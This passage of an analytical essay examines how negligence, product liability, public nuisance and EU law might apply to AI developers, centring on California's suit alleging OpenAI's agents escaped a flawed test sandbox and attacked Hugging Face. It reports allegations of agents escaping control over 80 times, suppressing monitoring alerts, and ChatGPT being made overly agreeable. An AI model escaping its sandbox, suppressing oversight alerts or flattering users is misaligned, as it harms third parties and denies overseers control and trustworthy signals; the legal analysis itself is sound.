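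### Negligence

A claimant in a negligence case must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. American courts often judge reasonable care by what others in the industry do, but they aren't bound by it. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver, even though going without one was common practice, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. They argue that voluntary safety standards can carry legal weight too, since a court may treat them as evidence of reasonable care.

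By that reasoning, the developer in the earlier worked example would be negligent if it skipped the 100-million-dollar test that cut expected harm by 500 million, even if every other developer skipped it too. Its victims could still lose on causation, because they would normally have to show that the test would more likely than not have prevented the disaster. Skipping the test left the risk at 0.10% instead of 0.05%, so if the disaster happens, there is exactly a 50% chance that the test would have prevented it, which falls just short of that standard. If the test would have cut the risk to 0.04%, the chance would be 60% and the victims could recover all their losses. In medical cases, some courts avoid this all-or-nothing result by awarding part of the loss to a patient whose doctor reduced their chance of getting better.

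Foreseeability is central to several suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. One claimant alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that a chatbot isn't liable for someone's criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A deliberate crime often relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability, unless that crime was the danger the wrongdoer should have guarded against. For example, a hotel that leaves its master keys on the front desk can't put all the blame on a burglar who uses them. On 25 November OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss the amended claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting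 Claims Still Fail*).

A developer has a weaker excuse when the intervening act is its AI agent's. The law doesn't treat software as a person, so a developer whose agent attacks a stranger can't blame the agent, much as a dog's owner can't blame the dog. But the developer may not have been careless if nobody could have foreseen the attack. Kierans and colleagues would hold developers to a stricter rule from nuclear power, where operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators failed to provide adequate security.

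Even a careless developer may owe nothing for purely financial losses. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost customers because of a gas leak near Los Angeles, since the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property. The 40,000 unpaid workers in the payroll example would face the same obstacle if they sued the developer. They could demand their wages from their employers, who could sue the payroll firm, which could sue the developer if its contract allowed. Software contracts commonly limit such claims, so the developer might never pay for a loss it could easily have prevented.

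### Defective products

Under strict product liability, claimants don't have to prove carelessness. A manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning, injures someone. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges both kinds of defect, then repeats the claims as negligence in case the court rejects strict liability. Lines also alleges "negligent undertaking", which means taking on a safety task and doing it badly.

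Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. It held that the ideas in a book aren't a product, but contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. The payroll agent seems closer to a chart, because it deletes the files itself. A chatbot's advice is harder to classify. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot a 14-year-old had used before his suicide. She treated the app as a product where the claim concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed, but didn't decide whether it was defective. According to Field, OpenAI argues in the Florida State cases that ChatGPT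 isn't a product at all.

California's courts have not given a final answer either. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a court agreed to coordinate private suits against OpenAI, but that order was procedural.

Product liability is of little use when a model was never released. OpenAI didn't sell its research model to Hugging Face or anyone else, so there was no customer to warn and no product on the market.

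### California's case

California avoids this problem by suing over OpenAI's conduct. One of its two claims is public nuisance, an old doctrine that officials have used against people who block roads or pollute rivers. The state must show that OpenAI substantially and unreasonably interfered with something that a considerable number of people share, and that the harm outweighs the social value of its conduct. The other claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

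In *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a "flawed and exploitable" environment. He also alleges that the company assured the public that it kept these tests under strict control, then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on these allegations.

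The most striking allegation is that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that Bonta's office put the number at "at least 80". OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have involved only one agent opening a web page it should not have been able to reach. The count also means little without the number of tests. In a million test runs, 80 losses of control would be one in 12,500, though a low rate would not reduce any harm to Hugging Face.

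OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. The complaint about being singled out is fair, but the tugboat's owner could have said much the same. The later measures are relevant to whether a court still needs to order changes, but they don't show that the tests were reasonable in July.

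OpenAI's better defence to the nuisance claim is that the tests were valuable, because it ran them to learn which safeguards its models needed. California can answer that safer tests would have produced the same information, so much may depend on whether OpenAI could have isolated its agents properly before 7 July. The state also has to show that a considerable number of people were affected, not just one company. State courts have differed on whether nuisance law covers the way companies market their products. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a public nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing its dangers. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to extend that state's nuisance law to the marketing of opioids.

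California is seeking civil penalties, restitution, any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct, and a court order requiring the company to make its development and testing safe. The penalties are up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court held both named companies liable and counted 80 incidents as violations, the maximum would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation for each of 100,000 customers given a misleading promise about safety, the maximum would be $500 million.

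A court order could matter more than any money awarded, because a judge who required OpenAI to meet a standard before running dangerous tests would in effect create the pre-release duty that legislators have not. But judges know little about sandboxes and would probably need an outside expert to tell them whether the company had complied.

The lawsuit may also uncover more information. California alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. In a lawsuit, a claimant can ask a judge to order the defendant to hand over relevant records and let staff be questioned under oath. If the case gets that far, the state could examine the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, which the outside investigators had no mandate to judge. A settlement before then could leave the public knowing little more than it does now.

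### The suits over ChatGPT

Other states have sued OpenAI over a product that millions of people already use. Florida was first, on 1 June.

| | California | Florida | Eight states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 16 November 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 14 October 2026, each in its own courts |
| Conduct at issue | Development and testing, and what OpenAI said about them | Design and marketing of ChatGPT | Design and marketing of ChatGPT, especially its effects on children |
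| Main claims | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance | Consumer protection, public nuisance |
| Remedies sought | Court orders, penalties, restitution, profits | Court orders, penalties, damages, profits | Court orders, penalties, damages, profits from young users who were harmed |

In *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), Florida's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as trustworthy while knowing that it was unreliable and dangerous to vulnerable people. Florida wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana have also sued. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT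 to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it for longer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had added parental controls, reminders to take breaks and protections suited to a user's age.

These claims also concern choices OpenAI made before release, namely how agreeable to make the chatbot and what to warn people about. But the states can point to a product, users and injuries, while California has to rely much more on the danger of the testing itself.

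Some of the eight states also ask the courts to restrict OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Courts normally fit an order to the wrong a claimant has proved, and proof that a chatbot flatters teenagers would do little to justify restricting models that design their successors. California's evidence about testing would better support a restriction on development, though probably a narrower one than these states request.

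The state suits could change OpenAI's conduct even if no court decides these questions. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the October suits came after Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety. A company that might have to pay that much has a reason to change its product before trial, even if it expects to win.

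### Europe's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, settles that software, including AI systems, is a product, whether a company sells it with a device or runs it in the cloud. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products that companies place on the market from then on. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, although a substantial update can bring them under the new one.

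Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can also gain a presumption by showing that a defect or causal link is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions. It can't reduce what it owes an injured person merely because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm.

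However, only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and damage to data that isn't used for work at all. A user whose psychosis worsened because a chatbot confirmed his delusions might have a claim. The workers in the payroll example would not, because they lost wages, which the directive doesn't cover. The payroll firm would not either, because it is a company and the data it lost was business data. Hugging Face would fail for the same reason as the payroll firm, and also because the research model was never on the market.

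A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned a separate AI Liability Directive in early 2025. That proposal would have helped people bring fault-based claims, including some that product liability doesn't cover.

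### Should executives be personally liable?

Florida is suing Sam Altman as well as OpenAI, alleging that he personally directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose which features went into production. Texas has also sued him, according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). California has not named him as a defendant, although its complaint leaves room for 100 unnamed defendants. An executive isn't automatically liable for a company's wrongs, so Florida will have to prove its allegations about what Altman himself did or approved.

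In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026), Giorgos Tsetis argues that executives should face personal liability claims more often. Tsetis, who co-founded a hair-growth supplement company and now invests in Anthropic and xAI, says that personal liability made him worry about dangers that weren't on any checklist. Personal liability under American food and drug law can be severe. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rodents in one of its warehouses, because he had the authority to correct the problem.

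The case for holding executives personally liable is that they can gain far more from a rushed launch than they lose when the company is fined. Suppose a chief executive owns 2% of her company, and a rushed launch would add $20 billion to its value, making her $400 million richer. If the company later pays a $500 million fine, her share is only $10 million. A penalty she had to pay herself, or a prison sentence, would be much harder to treat as a business expense.

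The best argument against punishing executives is that those who fear punishment may protect themselves instead of the public. They could delay a useful system that carries a small risk, or avoid learning about problems. Tsetis would punish leaders who knowingly release dangerous systems, ignore warnings or underfund safety teams, not those whose honest efforts fail. But if liability depends on what an executive knew, she has a reason to discourage staff from telling her about problems. She could also have a subordinate sign the release, creating another moral crumple zone.

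Personal liability is easiest to justify when there is little doubt about who made the decision, such as a decision to lie to a regulator or override a written recommendation to stop a test. To discourage deliberate ignorance, the law could also require the person who approves a release to ask for the main test results and certify that she has read them.

### Can insurers price and police the risk?

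Insurers have made dangerous technology safer. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured because it would have to pay if they exploded. An insurer could similarly refuse to cover the payroll agent until the agent asked for approval before large deletions.

But boilers mostly explode one at a time. Suppose an insurer covers all 5,000 customers of the payroll agent, and each has a 1% chance of losing a million dollars in a year. The insurer should expect to pay $50 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost always pay between $30 million and $70 million, and it can set a sensible premium. If they all come from a single flaw with a 1% chance of affecting every customer at once, the average is still $50 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $5 billion in a bad one. It would need far more capital, and even after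 decades without a loss, it would have little evidence of whether the true risk was 1% or 3%.

Some insurers would rather not cover generative AI, and Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for it in January 2026. California law also forbids insurance against penalties and restitution when the attorney general brings an unfair competition case. Insurers therefore have no money at stake in that part of Bonta's suit and no reason to police the conduct behind it, though OpenAI would have to pay any penalties or restitution itself.

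Kierans and colleagues draw on American nuclear law, which caps operators' liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. They suggest that a cap could persuade AI companies to adopt rigorous standards voluntarily. A cap close to the most a company could pay anyway would weaken deterrence only slightly, but victims of a larger disaster would still go uncompensated unless the government paid them. Insurance seems most promising for frequent, limited harms like lost files, where insurers can learn from claims and check precautions cheaply.

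### When honest records become evidence

Developers' own safety warnings and reports can help the people who sue them. California cites OpenAI's long history of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that it knew the danger. According to the Associated Press, Attorney General Rob Bonta also cited the company's own reports that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state would have had less to quote from a company that kept these findings private.

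A precaution can become evidence against a developer that later drops it. *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, alleges that OpenAI's products are defective partly because the company removed safety measures it had once considered essential. Lawyers may therefore advise developers to promise less, write vague reports and run fewer tests that could produce alarming results.

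Whether that advice would save money depends on how courts treat ignorance. Suppose a test costs 1 million dollars and has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw, which would cost 5 million to fix. Testing then costs the company 1.5 million on average. Without the test, an undetected flaw would cause 20 million dollars of harm, so the expected harm is 2 million. Testing saves the company money only if it has more than a 75% chance of having to pay for that harm. Strict liability could make payment almost certain. Under negligence, claimants may struggle to prove what a test would have found, so the company might save money by not testing.

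Kierans and colleagues think that thorough documentation reduces a careful developer's exposure to liability. They cite nuclear industry research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records could do this and make insurance easier to get. This is plausible for a company that finds a flaw and fixes it, because the record proves that it took care. If the company finds the flaw and sells the agent anyway, the same record rightly counts against it. The case is harder when a company recorded a vague worry among hundreds of others and reasonably gave it low priority, because a worry that came true will look obvious to a jury.

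American law already protects some honesty after an accident. Judges generally don't let claimants use a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise leave the danger in place. Federal law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages, but allows evidence of the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI could protect the analysis a developer shares with an independent investigator after an incident. It should not protect test logs or records of release decisions, or a developer could hide its worst choices by sending them to the investigator. Under that rule, someone harmed in the Hugging Face attack could still use the alert of 27 June as evidence, but not OpenAI's later explanation of how other developers could avoid the same mistake.
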